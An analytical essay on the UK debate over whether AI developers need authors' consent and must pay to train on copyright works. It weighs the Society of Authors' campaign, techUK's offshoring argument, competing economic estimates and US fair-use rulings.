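# The case against the Society of Authors' demand for consent and payment in AI training

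## What the Society of Authors asks for, and the UK law in dispute

The Society of Authors, founded in 1884, is the UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, with about 12,500 members. Since 2022 it has campaigned over generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. This software runs on a model that gets its abilities from training, in which it processes very large amounts of text, images or sound and adjusts its internal numbers. The Society wants developers to ask authors before training on their work and to pay them, but developers have mostly done neither.

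Technology trade bodies and advocates of open research object to this demand. They seldom name the Society, but they oppose a position it shares with photographers, newspapers, publishers and the music industry. One of these allies often replies to them.

### The letters

In May 2024 the Society's members voted, at an extraordinary general meeting, for a resolution that they do not consent to developers of generative AI using their works. In August the Society wrote to technology companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple and Meta. The Bookseller reported that it gave them seven days to acknowledge the letter and 21 to send a substantive answer, and that it called unlicensed use "plainly against UK law". The law firm Lewis Silkin listed the Society's six requests. Each company should:

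- identify the works it has used so far to develop its models
- send properly detailed requests when it wants to use members' works in future
- get the rights holder's permission before using any copyright work
- pay appropriately for every use, past and future
- credit the author in all cases
- remove, on request, any work it used without permission, and prove that it has done so

The last of these is the hardest to meet. A company can delete a book from a dataset, but it can't as easily remove the book's influence from a model already trained on it. Anna Ganley, the Society's chief executive, partly conceded this when she explained that publishers' AI licences run in perpetuity because the model has already ingested the work.

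The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group to which the Society belongs and which Ganley now chairs, sent a similar letter the same month. It added that creators may withhold consent on ethical as well as economic grounds. So the campaigners want the right to refuse as well as payment, and a scheme that paid every author but let none refuse would meet only the demand for payment.

Lewis Silkin also saw a possible legal purpose in the letters. EU law lets anyone with lawful access copy works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has expressly objected, and a letter on behalf of 12,000 members might count as an objection. It might not, because the EU directive's example of how to object for works online is a machine-readable notice.

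Ganley told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 4 November 2025 that the Society and the Alliance had written to more than 70 technology companies (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Very few replied. Most of those that did said they already had a lawful basis for using the material, and none acknowledged needing a licence. Ganley did not name the companies or the legal basis they relied on. They might have meant American law, the EU exception, or that they train outside the UK, which are quite different arguments. But if her summary is right, the companies were denying that they owed anything, rather than disputing the price.

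### The Society's reasons

Ganley first argues that copyright exists so that authors can earn money by controlling who may copy their work, and that copying without permission takes that control away. She told the committee that developers had taken millions of books and articles from pirate libraries because it was quicker than licensing them, and she called this theft.

Ganley's best evidence that developers had an alternative is that some have paid. HarperCollins has an AI licensing deal that requires each author's consent, and academic publishers have sold access too. According to The Bookseller, Informa, the parent of Taylor & Francis, expected £58 million from such sales in 2024, and Wiley earned $23 million from one unnamed company. Ganley says developers pay for what they cannot scrape online. On that account, payment depends on how easily a developer could get hold of a work, which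 is hard to defend as a principle.

An individual author can do little about this. Ganley put authors' median income from book sales at £7,000 a year, while the AI companies are among the most valuable in the world and mostly do not disclose what they trained on. She cited Bartz v Anthropic, an American lawsuit over pirated books, as proof that developers can disclose their data when they have to. She also said that authors "are not against AI but they are against their work being stolen".

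She also reported figures on harm from surveys of members in 2024 and 2025, without giving sample sizes. 86% of authors said AI had already reduced their ability to earn, more than 57% no longer thought creative work was a sustainable career, and 93% of members called AI an existential threat to their employment.

The Society repeated some of these numbers in January 2026 in *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Gen AI*, a report it published with the Association of Illustrators, the Independent Society of Musicians, the Association of Photographers and the performers' union Equity. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* cites several more figures from the report: 72% of authors said job opportunities had shrunk, and 43% of literary translators and 37% of the Society's illustrators said AI had lowered their earnings. The five bodies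 represent over 80,000 people but did not poll them together. The report draws on each organisation's recent surveys and published information, according to the press release in the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026).

Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* attributes the translators' figure to the Society's 2024 survey, which also found that 36% of translators had lost work. The survey ran through January 2024 and, according to the European Writers' Council (2024), drew 787 responses from members and other authors. Even if all the respondents were members, they would make up only about 6% of the membership, and the people AI had hurt had the most reason to respond.

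Ganley called translators the "canaries in the coalmine", yet only 43% of them reported a loss of income at the start of 2024, against 86% of all authors in the later survey. These figures are hard to reconcile. Conditions may have got much worse between the surveys, since the models certainly improved, or the later survey may have asked a different question or reached an angrier group. The direction of the results is believable and fits translators' accounts of correcting machine output for lower fees, but the percentages deserve much less weight.

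The report's most striking statistic is that 99% of some 10,000 creators said developers had scraped their work without consent, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, a law firm's summary. Some authors have been able to look themselves up in searchable copies of pirated datasets. But Ganley's own complaint is that creators cannot know where their work has gone without disclosure, so most respondents must have been reporting a belief, though quite possibly a correct one.

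Ganley also cited a 60% fall in authors' earnings over 16 years. Most of that period came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the fall shows how little financial security authors had, not how AI affected them.

Paying authors for training data would also not restore the work they lose to AI. A translator loses a commission because a model can produce a usable translation, whether or not the developer paid for its training data. Payment would compensate authors for the use of their books, and might be right on that ground alone. Refusing consent might bring commissions back, if so many authors refused that the models became noticeably worse.

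### The law as it stands

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the owner of a work has the exclusive right to copy it, and copying includes storing it electronically. Anyone else needs permission unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. A developer usually makes copies when downloading works, when assembling and cleaning a dataset, and when feeding it to the model.

The exception closest to training is section 29A, which Parliament added in 2014. It covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large collections of works to find patterns. A person who already has lawful access to a work, through a subscription for example, may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable and may not pass the copy on without permission or use it for something else. A publisher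 cannot remove the right by contract. Researchers complain that the exception is too narrow. It does not help a company building a product for sale, because the company's purpose is commercial. That is true whether or not training is a kind of TDM, which is disputed.

The Society's reading of the law is strong on commercial training inside the UK but much weaker on training elsewhere, because the right to control copying applies only to copying done in the UK. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the AI company Stability AI in London over the training of its image generator. Getty dropped that part of its claim in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK, so the court never ruled on it.

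This matters because Ganley told the committee that "We do not need any changes to the copyright system". What she asked for was regulation that would let authors use the rights they have. Her five requests were:

- transparency rules, including compulsory disclosure of the specific materials used in training
- records of how developers collected and used protected data, in a form that others can audit
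- openness about how AI systems work and reach decisions
- clear labels on AI-generated output
- consistency between countries

None of the five is a payment scheme. The idea is that once developers have to disclose the individual works they used in training (source-level transparency), authors can show infringement and developers will have to negotiate.

That works only where UK law covers the copying. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association, sitting beside Ganley, went further. He wanted any developer who sells AI products in Britain to be required to negotiate with rights holders, with legislation to follow if they do not. *Brave New World?* also goes beyond enforcement. Its five demands, known by the acronym CLEAR, are consent, licensing by sector, ethical use of lawfully licensed data, accountability and remuneration, and the five bodies suggest that Parliament may need to set minimum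 standards for consent and pay. The Society can fairly say that it wants no new exception to copyright, but not that it wants no new law.

### Four options and what became of them

In June 2023 the Intellectual Property Office began work on a voluntary code of practice to make licences for data mining easier to get, but the two sides could not agree on one. The government then consulted on four options from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025.

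| Option | What the law would be | The government's view at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No change | Leaves both sides uncertain and dependent on the courts |
| 1 | Developers need a licence in all cases | Gives rights holders control, but makes the UK less competitive |
| 2 | A broad TDM exception, so developers need no permission | Helps developers, but gives rights holders too little control |
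| 3 | A TDM exception with an opt-out, plus transparency rules | Preferred |

Option 3 resembles the EU rule. A developer with lawful access could train on any work unless its rights holder had reserved it, normally in machine-readable form. The Society wants an opt-in instead, under which a developer could train on a work only if the rights holder had agreed. Its position does not match any single option neatly. Ganley's "no changes" sounds like Option 0 and her disclosure rules sound like the transparency half of Option 3, but the demand for permission every time is Option 1. On the other side, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, wanted an exception.

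The consultation drew 11,520 responses. In a progress statement of December 2025, the government reported that 88% of people who used its online form backed Option 1, 7% Option 0, 3% Option 3 (the government's own preference) and 0.5% Option 2. People chose whether to respond, creators had far more reason to than most, and some respondents sent template letters that campaigners had circulated. The result is therefore good evidence that creators would fight Option 3, but it is rather poor evidence of what the wider public thinks and has no bearing on whether Option 1 would work.

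The Lords committee that had heard Ganley published its report on 6 March 2026 and largely took the creators' side. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee found that copyright law was not outdated and did not need reform. It blamed the threat to creators on widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency. Baroness Keeley, its chair, later called the opt-out plan unworkable and unfair to individual rights holders, and urged the government to create the conditions for a licensing market that was already emerging.

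On 18 March the government published a report that Parliament had required under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and dropped its preference for Option 3, a broad exception with an opt-out. In its headline that day, the Society described this as scrapping the exception, but the exception had never become law, and the government had stopped preferring it without ruling it out. The government repeated in its May reply to the Lords that it no longer had this preference, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

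In practice, this left the UK with Option 0. The Society had stopped the change it feared most but won neither compulsory disclosure nor payment. In October 2026, with a new government in office, Ganley was still complaining of a "vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments" and asking ministers to enforce existing copyright law.

That same month, the Society's members showed that they would let it concede little on generative AI. On 14 October it joined writers' bodies from four other countries in a charter under which publishers, agents and prize bodies could pledge to use generative AI openly and responsibly (Davis, 2026, *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*). Members protested, and Ganley (2026) replied the next day in *CEO Blog* that the Society's position had not changed and that no use of generative AI could be truly ethical. The novelist KJ Charles was unpersuaded.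 She objected in *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors* that the Society had not consulted members, that the charter conceded that generative AI could be used ethically, and that nobody would check on the signatories. The Society withdrew on 21 October and left the next steps to its annual general meeting on 19 November (Davis, 2026, *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*). No public account of what the meeting decided has surfaced. The charter concerned publishers' use of AI and not the terms for training, so the protest is only indirect evidence of what licence members might accept. But two of Ganley's reasons for her view, environmental damage and harm to disempowered communities, would remain however much developers paid.

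## Technology companies' case that the rules would drive AI development abroad

The trade body techUK, which has almost 1,200 member companies, does not say that authors deserve nothing. Some of its members own valuable copyrights themselves. Its objection is that a British consent rule would fail to protect authors, because developers would train elsewhere. techUK (2026) put this most fully in its response to the Lords committee's March report. The argument goes like this:

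1. A company can train a model in any country and then sell access to it in Britain.
2. The US, Japan, Singapore and the EU all make it easier than the UK does to train on copyright works without a licence.
3. Companies will therefore train in those places, and Britain will lose the investment, the jobs and the demand for data centres that training brings.
4. Authors will gain nothing in exchange, because the models trained abroad will use their books anyway.

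Britain's choice, in techUK's phrase, is whether to be "an AI maker or an AI taker".

techUK's first preference was Option 2, the broad exception. As the 2024 consultation closed, Walker and Verseckaite (2025), in *AI, creativity, and copyright*, wrote for techUK that this would give the UK's AI sector the strongest competitive advantage. They would accept Option 3, the exception with an opt-out, as "the very minimum needed to remain competitive". Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, was still defending Option 3 before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December 2025, although the chair told him that the government had moved on. He argued that the exception would bring training to Britain and the opt-out would then get rights holders and developers negotiating. So techUK also says it wants a licensing market, but it thinks the exception has to come first.

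Representatives of two other trade bodies gave evidence with him. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition wanted an exception for commercial use, citing university researchers who lose the protection of section 29A once they found a company to sell what they have built. Matthew Sinclair spoke for the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include many of the largest AI developers. He said it makes no difference to the creative industries whether companies train in Britain or in the US, so only the UK's AI industry has anything at stake.

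Two think tanks make similar arguments. Onward's *Permission to learn*, presented as its author's own opinion, says that British firms already train abroad because Britain has no commercial exception to copyright, and that opt-in licensing would push companies, computing power and talent offshore. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting copyright* is milder. It calls the law on training contested, regrets that people treat the dispute as a zero-sum game, and would rather help creators by means other than strict copyright.

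### Where the copying happens

The claim that authors would gain nothing depends on UK copyright law not covering training done abroad, as Getty Images v Stability AI illustrates. Although Stability is a British company, Getty had to drop its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. Ali told the Lords that Stability had trained lawfully in the US, but the High Court never decided whether the training was lawful there.

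Getty also argued that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" under the 1988 Act. The Act restricts importing and dealing in such copies, and an article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, such as a model. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

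On the High Court's reading, if a company copies a British novel onto a server in Virginia, trains a model on it there and sells the model's services in London, the author has no claim in the UK over the training, though American law might allow one in the US. This part of techUK's case is sound. The journalist James O'Malley adds in *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position* that no treaty covers training. Countries have long recognised each other's copyrights, but they have not agreed on whether training needs a licence.

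### Does copyright decide where companies train?

It is harder to show that British copyright law drives the investment abroad. The EU adopted its exception in 2019 and Japan's is about as old, yet Walker told the Lords that companies do most of their training in the US. If a clear exception were enough to attract training, more of it should have gone to Europe and Japan. American law is not especially clear, since by Walker's count some 20 significant lawsuits were testing it. Capital, chips and the presence of the big developers seem likelier to explain America's lead.

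In Ali's view, an exception could still be necessary without being sufficient, because copyright "acts as a ceiling" and public money for computing power and data centres will not do enough if start-ups cannot access data. Sinclair similarly said that bad copyright rules could waste the effort spent on energy and skills. When Baroness Keeley, the chair, asked how copyright compared with the other factors, Walker called it "of pretty equal relevance" to computing power, energy prices, capital and skills, a more modest claim than techUK's slogan. Walker also mentioned that a recent index had ranked the UK fourth in the world for AI innovation, a position it reached without a commercial exception.

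Walker pointed out that energy matters less for small models and for refining existing ones. Copyright might be a bigger part of the problem for this kind of work, which a British start-up could realistically do.

Some of a company's work can stay in Britain when its training moves abroad. Stability trained abroad but remained a British company, and its programmers could work in London on servers in another country. Britain most clearly loses demand for data centres, which techUK stresses, and those are the investments most exposed to British energy prices. O'Malley argues that Anthropic, which ministers were courting in spring 2026, would be less likely to move its headquarters to London if training could get it into legal trouble. That may be true, but a company can have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another.

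### Three estimates of the loss

Three studies estimate what Britain stands to lose. Walker and Verseckaite cited one from UK Day One, published by the think tank Centre for British Progress. The consultancy Europe Economics wrote *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025) for CCIA, and Microsoft commissioned Public First's *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses*.

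| Study | Who paid | Method | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Day One | techUK does not say | Compares AI investment in the US with that in the UK and EU | Over five years, a £29.9 billion loss under licensing only, or a £22.16 billion gain under a broad exception |
| Europe Economics | CCIA | Applies a poll of 500 people in UK AI to the UK's share of world investment | £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion less AI investment in 2025 without an exception |
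| Public First | Microsoft | Surveys 1,000 businesses and models how AI adoption affects their tasks | By 2035 AI adds £290 billion under opt-in licensing, against £510 billion under the most permissive rules |

The UK Day One loss averages about £6 billion a year, slightly more than the £5.8 billion that techUK says in the same article the whole AI industry adds to the economy. Over 20 years the loss grows to £182 billion and the gain to £131.61 billion, though the second figure is probably more precise than a forecast about AI in the 2040s can justify.

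Sinclair described the method in CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026). The study compares the growth of AI investment in the US, under fair use, with growth in the UK and the EU, which it treats as more restrictive. It also assumes that the UK removes the other constraints on investment, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what copyright reform might achieve than to a forecast. Grouping the EU with the UK is also awkward for techUK, which cites the EU as one of the permissive places that Britain must catch up with. If AI investment in the EU lags despite its copyright exception, Option 3, which resembles that exception, may not do much for Britain.

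Europe Economics sets out its calculation, so its estimate is the easiest to check. It starts from a forecast of $320 billion in world AI investment in 2025, assumes the UK receives its usual 2%, or $6.4 billion, and counts 67.5% of that, or $4.3 billion, as dependent on text and data mining. The 67.5% is the average answer from the 500 developers, investors and others whom JL Partners polled for CCIA. The poll asked about the share of tasks, but Europe Economics treats the answer as a share of money. UK investment dependent on text and data mining was $3.2 billion in 2024. Europe Economics assumes that without an exception it would either stay at that level or fall by 40% to $1.9 billion. The shortfall is therefore $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion, or 17% to 38% of all UK AI investment.

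The lower figure is one year's growth, which Europe Economics assumes would be lost without an exception. The 40% fall comes from poll respondents' estimates of how much AI work would stay in the UK if developers had no legal protection for text and data mining and risked breaching copyright. But commercial developers already had no exception in 2024, when investors put in the $3.2 billion. Europe Economics replies that investors may have been counting on an exception and would leave if the government refused one. That is possible, but the forecast was for 2025, which also passed without an exception, so CCIA could have compared it with actual investment that year. Sinclair's defence of the study in March 2026 does not include this comparison.

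Sinclair rounded the range to "20% to 40%" for the Lords. Keeley asked several times what it was a percentage of, and Sinclair eventually put the amount at £1 billion to £2 billion a year. The two ranges imply total UK AI investment of about £5 billion, which is consistent with the study. The pound figures include about £0.2 billion for academic research, legal and financial analysis, and healthcare, which Europe Economics counts separately from AI, but this is a small error.

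Public First's figure is much larger because it covers the whole economy. Public First estimates that opt-in licensing would forfeit £220 billion, or 43% of the possible gain. An exception with an opt-out and transparency rules, the compromise techUK accepts, would forfeit £60 billion, so opt-in would cost £160 billion more.

More importantly, the £220 billion is an estimate of what businesses gain by adopting AI, whereas techUK's argument is mostly about where companies train it. The figure is therefore a poor measure of what Britain loses when training moves abroad. If Britain becomes a market for models trained elsewhere, as techUK predicts, a British accountancy firm can still get much of the gain by using an American model. techUK's *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026) does warn that adoption would suffer as well as development. Businesses would lose out where they mine texts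 or adapt models themselves, or if developers kept products out of the UK.

### The publishers' review and the government's assessment

In March 2026 the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum reviewed all three studies. The News Media Association, the Publishers Association and Publishers' Licensing Services paid for the review, so it has interested funders too. According to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026), the review found that none of the studies demonstrates net growth. The reviewers said all three leave out losses to the creative industries and the growing market for licences. They also said the studies treat copyright as the main constraint on AI and neglect skills, computing power, energy and land.

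Sinclair replied the same day that the studies never claimed to be complete appraisals, and that Europe Economics and Public First start from existing activity, which already reflects energy costs and other factors. He is right about the starting point, and a study may reasonably answer a narrow question. But techUK and CCIA use the narrow answers to argue for changing the law, and that argument should also account for the losses.

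Sinclair had a better point about licensing. Every deal that Oliver & Ohlbaum cited involved at least one American party, so a licensing market can evidently grow in a country that gives training some legal protection. But American developers sign those deals while facing lawsuits, and a clear British exception would remove that pressure.

The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* calls the economic effect of the existing law on text and data mining uncertain. Officials did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis because of significant gaps in the evidence, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Copyright and AI in the UK*. But O'Malley quotes two passages from the assessment that support techUK's case. Officials expected the current law to remain a "significant constraint on competitive general-purpose model training in the UK", and thought that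 requiring licences "could dampen UK development and adoption of AI".

However, Cambridge researchers found no proof that copyright reform would raise investment, according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Government’s proposed ‘opt-out’ model for training AI* (2025). The present law probably keeps some training out of Britain, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

### What the Society and its allies reply

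The Society does not seem to have answered techUK's argument directly. Ganley gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee five weeks before Walker did. She objected to trillion-dollar companies training commercial products "without paying for their raw materials", and said that Britain could not champion innovation by "exploiting the very creativity upon which it depends".

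Ganley's remark is a good answer to anyone who says that large developers need free books. They pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and could pay for books too, though start-ups may not be able to. But the remark does not show that large developers would train in Britain, because a company that can easily afford to pay for books there may still prefer to train in Virginia without paying. Ganley also makes a moral claim, that an industry should not depend on unpaid work even if the country profits from it. techUK's prediction that other countries will allow training on unpaid work anyway does not rebut that claim.

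Only one of Ganley's five requests to the Lords, consistency between countries, deals with where training happens. It would solve the problem if the US agreed, but O'Malley thinks no such agreement will come, because every country has a reason to be more permissive than its neighbours, and it is hard to see why the US would give up its advantage.

The Lords committee addressed the economic argument. Keeley called weakening copyright to attract American companies "a race to the bottom", quoted in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*. The committee also thought this policy a "poor bet", according to Music Week's *UK Music welcomes House Of Lords report highlighting 'clear and present danger'*. The creative industries contributed £124 billion in 2023 and employed 2.4 million people, while the AI sector contributed £12 billion in 2024 and employed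 86,000.

Ali had already objected that about 40% of the creative total is IT and computing services. Without them the creative industries still come to roughly £75 billion, six times the AI figure. But the comparison matters only if an exception would put much of that at risk, and Sinclair argued that it would not. He overstated this, because an exception would let companies adapt models in Britain without the licence they now need. Authors have little to lose from an exception if little commercial training happens in Britain, but if a good deal does, the present law is not driving it all away. CCIA fairly says that different companies respond differently, but in that case authors would lose something from an exception.

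Only Owen Meredith of the News Media Association directly addressed the problem of location. He told the Lords that he knew of no other supply chain in which Britain lets goods be stolen, exported as parts and then imported in a finished product. The High Court's ruling on Stable Diffusion, issued the same day, showed that this is not an accurate account of current law.

It is much stronger as a proposal for new law. If Parliament made negotiating with rights holders a condition of selling AI in Britain, as Meredith wants, developers could no longer escape the obligation by training abroad. Walker and Verseckaite of techUK asked the government not to impose copyright obligations on models trained abroad, arguing that this would create legal uncertainty and deter local development. Sinclair doubted that developers would find it worthwhile to license works for a model made specially for the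 UK. Ali worried that British start-ups building on American models might become liable for training data they cannot inspect.

These risks are real, but they differ from the ones techUK first raised. Britain would be risking its access to foreign models more than its share of training, and developers might pay to stay in the market or might delay their products. Ganley did not ask for such a rule. Without one, the Society cannot stop a developer from training on its members' books abroad and selling the resulting model in Britain.

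## The case that training is reading, and that research needs open access to texts

techUK's argument about location would count against any rule that made training in Britain more expensive. Two other arguments are about whether authors should have a say over training at all. One is that a model learns from books much as a reader does, and copyright has never covered reading. The other comes from libraries, universities and open-knowledge groups, who say that researchers should not need a new licence to analyse what they can already read.

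Critics often combine the argument that training is reading with the argument that research needs open access to texts. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), a coalition that campaigns for freer data mining, does this when it uses the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine". But the two arguments justify different exceptions. If training is only learning, no developer should need a licence. A cancer researcher's need for texts is a much weaker reason to let a company selling a chatbot use a novelist's work without consent or payment.

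### Learning and copying

Sinclair of CCIA told the Lords committee that learning was never "what copyright was intended to police". He said he reads copyright material all day and charges for work that draws on it, but owes the authors nothing unless he copies their work. He would apply the same standard to AI, so an author would have a claim if a model's output duplicated a work, but not if the model only took in publicly available information.

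Under settled law, copyright protects how an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a news article, whose facts another journalist may repeat in different words. Developers say that models keep only what copyright does not protect. A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next or missing word, and each work only slightly influences the result. Google told the 2024 consultation that its models are networks of "learned relationships", not databases.

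Viscount Colville objected that developers copy the texts they train on, whereas a person who reads a novel makes no copy that the law recognises. PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* quotes another witness, Dr Guadamuz, as saying that developers make such copies "in almost every case". Sinclair accepted this, but called the copying "non-expressive" because developers make the copies for analysis and generally do not share them publicly. He said other countries have passed exceptions for it for that reason.

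Developers would not need an exception if learning were simply outside copyright, so asking for one weakens the claim that it is. In its March report, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Lords committee similarly took the industry's demand for a commercial exception as a sign that the industry does not think existing exceptions clearly cover large-scale training.

EARE claims that existing exceptions permit training, including one for temporary copies. That exception covers transient or incidental copies with no independent economic significance, such as those in a browser's cache, and it is hard to see how it could cover a dataset that a company stores and reuses. The learning argument is therefore a case for changing British law rather than an account of what the law now allows.

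It is also doubtful that copying novels for training is non-expressive. *UK Government Copyright and AI Consultation* (2025), by OpenUK, which represents open technology businesses, says that mining extracts facts and patterns. But *UK AI Regulation*, by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects royalties for writers, argues that copyright protects an author's choice and presentation of words, and that developers value the same thing, since random or isolated words would be no substitute.

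ALCS has the stronger argument here. Software that searches medical papers for side effects needs the facts in them, but a model that writes fluent prose needs examples of how people write. It may learn only general features of style, which copyright does not protect, but its developer clearly wants more from the books than information. Even Japan, which Sinclair cited, limits its exception to uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work".

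Models sometimes also retain the expression in the texts they are trained on. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. Models are more likely to memorise material that appears many times in the training data, so memorisation probably affects famous books more than most Society members' books. Sinclair would in any case allow claims over copied output.

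Lord Knight objected that when he reads a book, someone has paid for it, and that the licence fee or advertising pays for television. Even library loans earn British authors a small sum from the state. Sinclair replied that developers should have lawful access, which means paying wherever there is a charge, but he rightly doubted that creators wanted developers simply to "pay the paywall charge once to learn". Knight's objection is an argument against piracy, but on its own it would only require each developer to pay an author roughly the price of one book.

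Authors have a better argument based on scale. Someone who learns from novels might write one competing novel a year, but a model can produce thousands for millions of customers. American judges disagree about how much this matters.

### Fair use in the American courts

US copyright law has no specific exception for training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case by weighing four factors:

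- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative"
- the nature of the work
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the market for the work

A court can therefore accept that a developer copied whole books and still find the copying lawful, if the model serves a new purpose and does not replace the books. The outcome is much the same as under Sinclair's account of non-expressive copying, but a judge must examine the evidence first.

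In Bartz v Anthropic, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that he considered training separately from Anthropic's library of pirated books. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint about competition from the model's output to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them, but held that fair use did not excuse downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a central library.

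Two days later, in Kadrey v Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison. He said that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Meta still won because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but Chhabria thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases.

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the Bartz case for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. When the parties announced the terms in September 2025, they said the settlement would cover about 500,000 books and pay about $3,000 for each, before legal fees. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office qualified, which left out many British ones.

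The $3,000 settled claims over pirated copies and is not a price for training. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought a second-hand copy, scanned it and trained on it without owing the author anything.

The first American appeal ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of Westlaw's case summaries and that Ross had not made fair use of them. On Brinsa's reading, the court gave more weight to the model's intended use as a competitor to Westlaw than to the training itself.

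Mills takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That is probably too broad, because the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Still, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, expects the reasoning to spread (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). American courts had not settled the question as of 5 November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*), so Sinclair was premature in telling the Lords that the US had "got there via fair use".

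### Why Britain cannot simply follow

British courts have no general power to excuse fair copying. The 1988 Act contains a closed list of exceptions, and even "fair dealing" covers only the purposes the Act names, such as quotation and news reporting. Baroness Keeley reminded Sinclair of this several times.

Eleonora Rosati, a law professor at Stockholm University, thinks people exaggerate the contrast. She told the Lords committee on 25 November 2025 that closed exceptions also depend on the facts and can accommodate new uses. Alina Trapova of University College London warned that fair use needs a large body of case law to be predictable. The US has one, but Britain would have to build its own through expensive lawsuits.

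Parliament could pass a new exception within the limits that the Berne Convention and later treaties set. Their three-step test requires an exception to cover only certain special cases, not conflict with a work's normal exploitation, and not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. The British Copyright Council said in its consultation response that Options 2 and 3 (the broad exception and the exception with an opt-out) fail every step. It cited a World Trade Organization case in which a panel found an American exemption too broad because the exemption let most bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying.

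The three-step test allows copyright exceptions only in special cases, and an exception that lets anyone mine anything for any purpose is hard to call special. The growing trade in training licences also makes it easier to argue that free training conflicts with normal exploitation. But the EU, Japan and Singapore all have exceptions that developers rely on, and only another government could take Britain to the WTO. The test is therefore a serious argument to put to Parliament, but it poses little legal threat. A narrow exception for research would also satisfy it more easily than a broad one for everybody.

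### What section 29A stops researchers from doing

The research argument is against section 29A's condition that the research be solely non-commercial, and it does not depend on whether a model learns like a person. EARE says that research projects often have mixed funding, company partners or goals that are not strictly non-commercial. Researchers also lose the section 29A exception once they start a company, as Ali told the Lords.

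Researchers have trouble sharing material even when no company is involved. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025), a consultation response from the University of Glasgow's copyright research centre, says that section 29A does not let researchers transfer knowledge in partnerships between universities or share training datasets with the wider research community. An opinion article in Times Higher Education, *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy*, also complains that NHS trusts must ask permission again before sharing training data that contains copyright works. Keller (2025), writing for the Open Future Foundation, points out that a journalist at a news company cannot use section 29A to analyse documents, because the employer is a business.

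EARE also fears that scientific publishers could decide which diseases researchers may study with AI. This fear overstates publishers' power over universities, because contracts cannot override section 29A. The fear is more realistic for a spin-out, which does need the publisher's permission.

Nobody has shown how much research this prevents. EARE cites Exscientia, a drug discovery company that came out of the University of Dundee and later worked with major pharmaceutical companies, but does not say that copyright held it back. Rosati told the Lords that section 29A was still untested in court and that she was not sure there was clear evidence it had failed. But the Act itself restricts sharing, so a cautious university lawyer would enforce those restrictions even if nobody had sued.

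### The remedies on offer

The critics agree about the problem far more than about the solution.

| Response | Remedy | Could a company train a commercial model on a novel without asking? | Should developers have to disclose sources? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EARE | Option 2 | Yes, with lawful access | No, disclosure should be voluntary |
| OpenUK | Option 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Keller, for Open Future | Option 3, plus a research exception with a public interest test | Yes, unless the rights holder has opted out | Yes |
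| CREATe | Opt-in, with free research before a product reaches the market | It could do the research, but would need licences to sell the product | Yes, once the product reaches the market |

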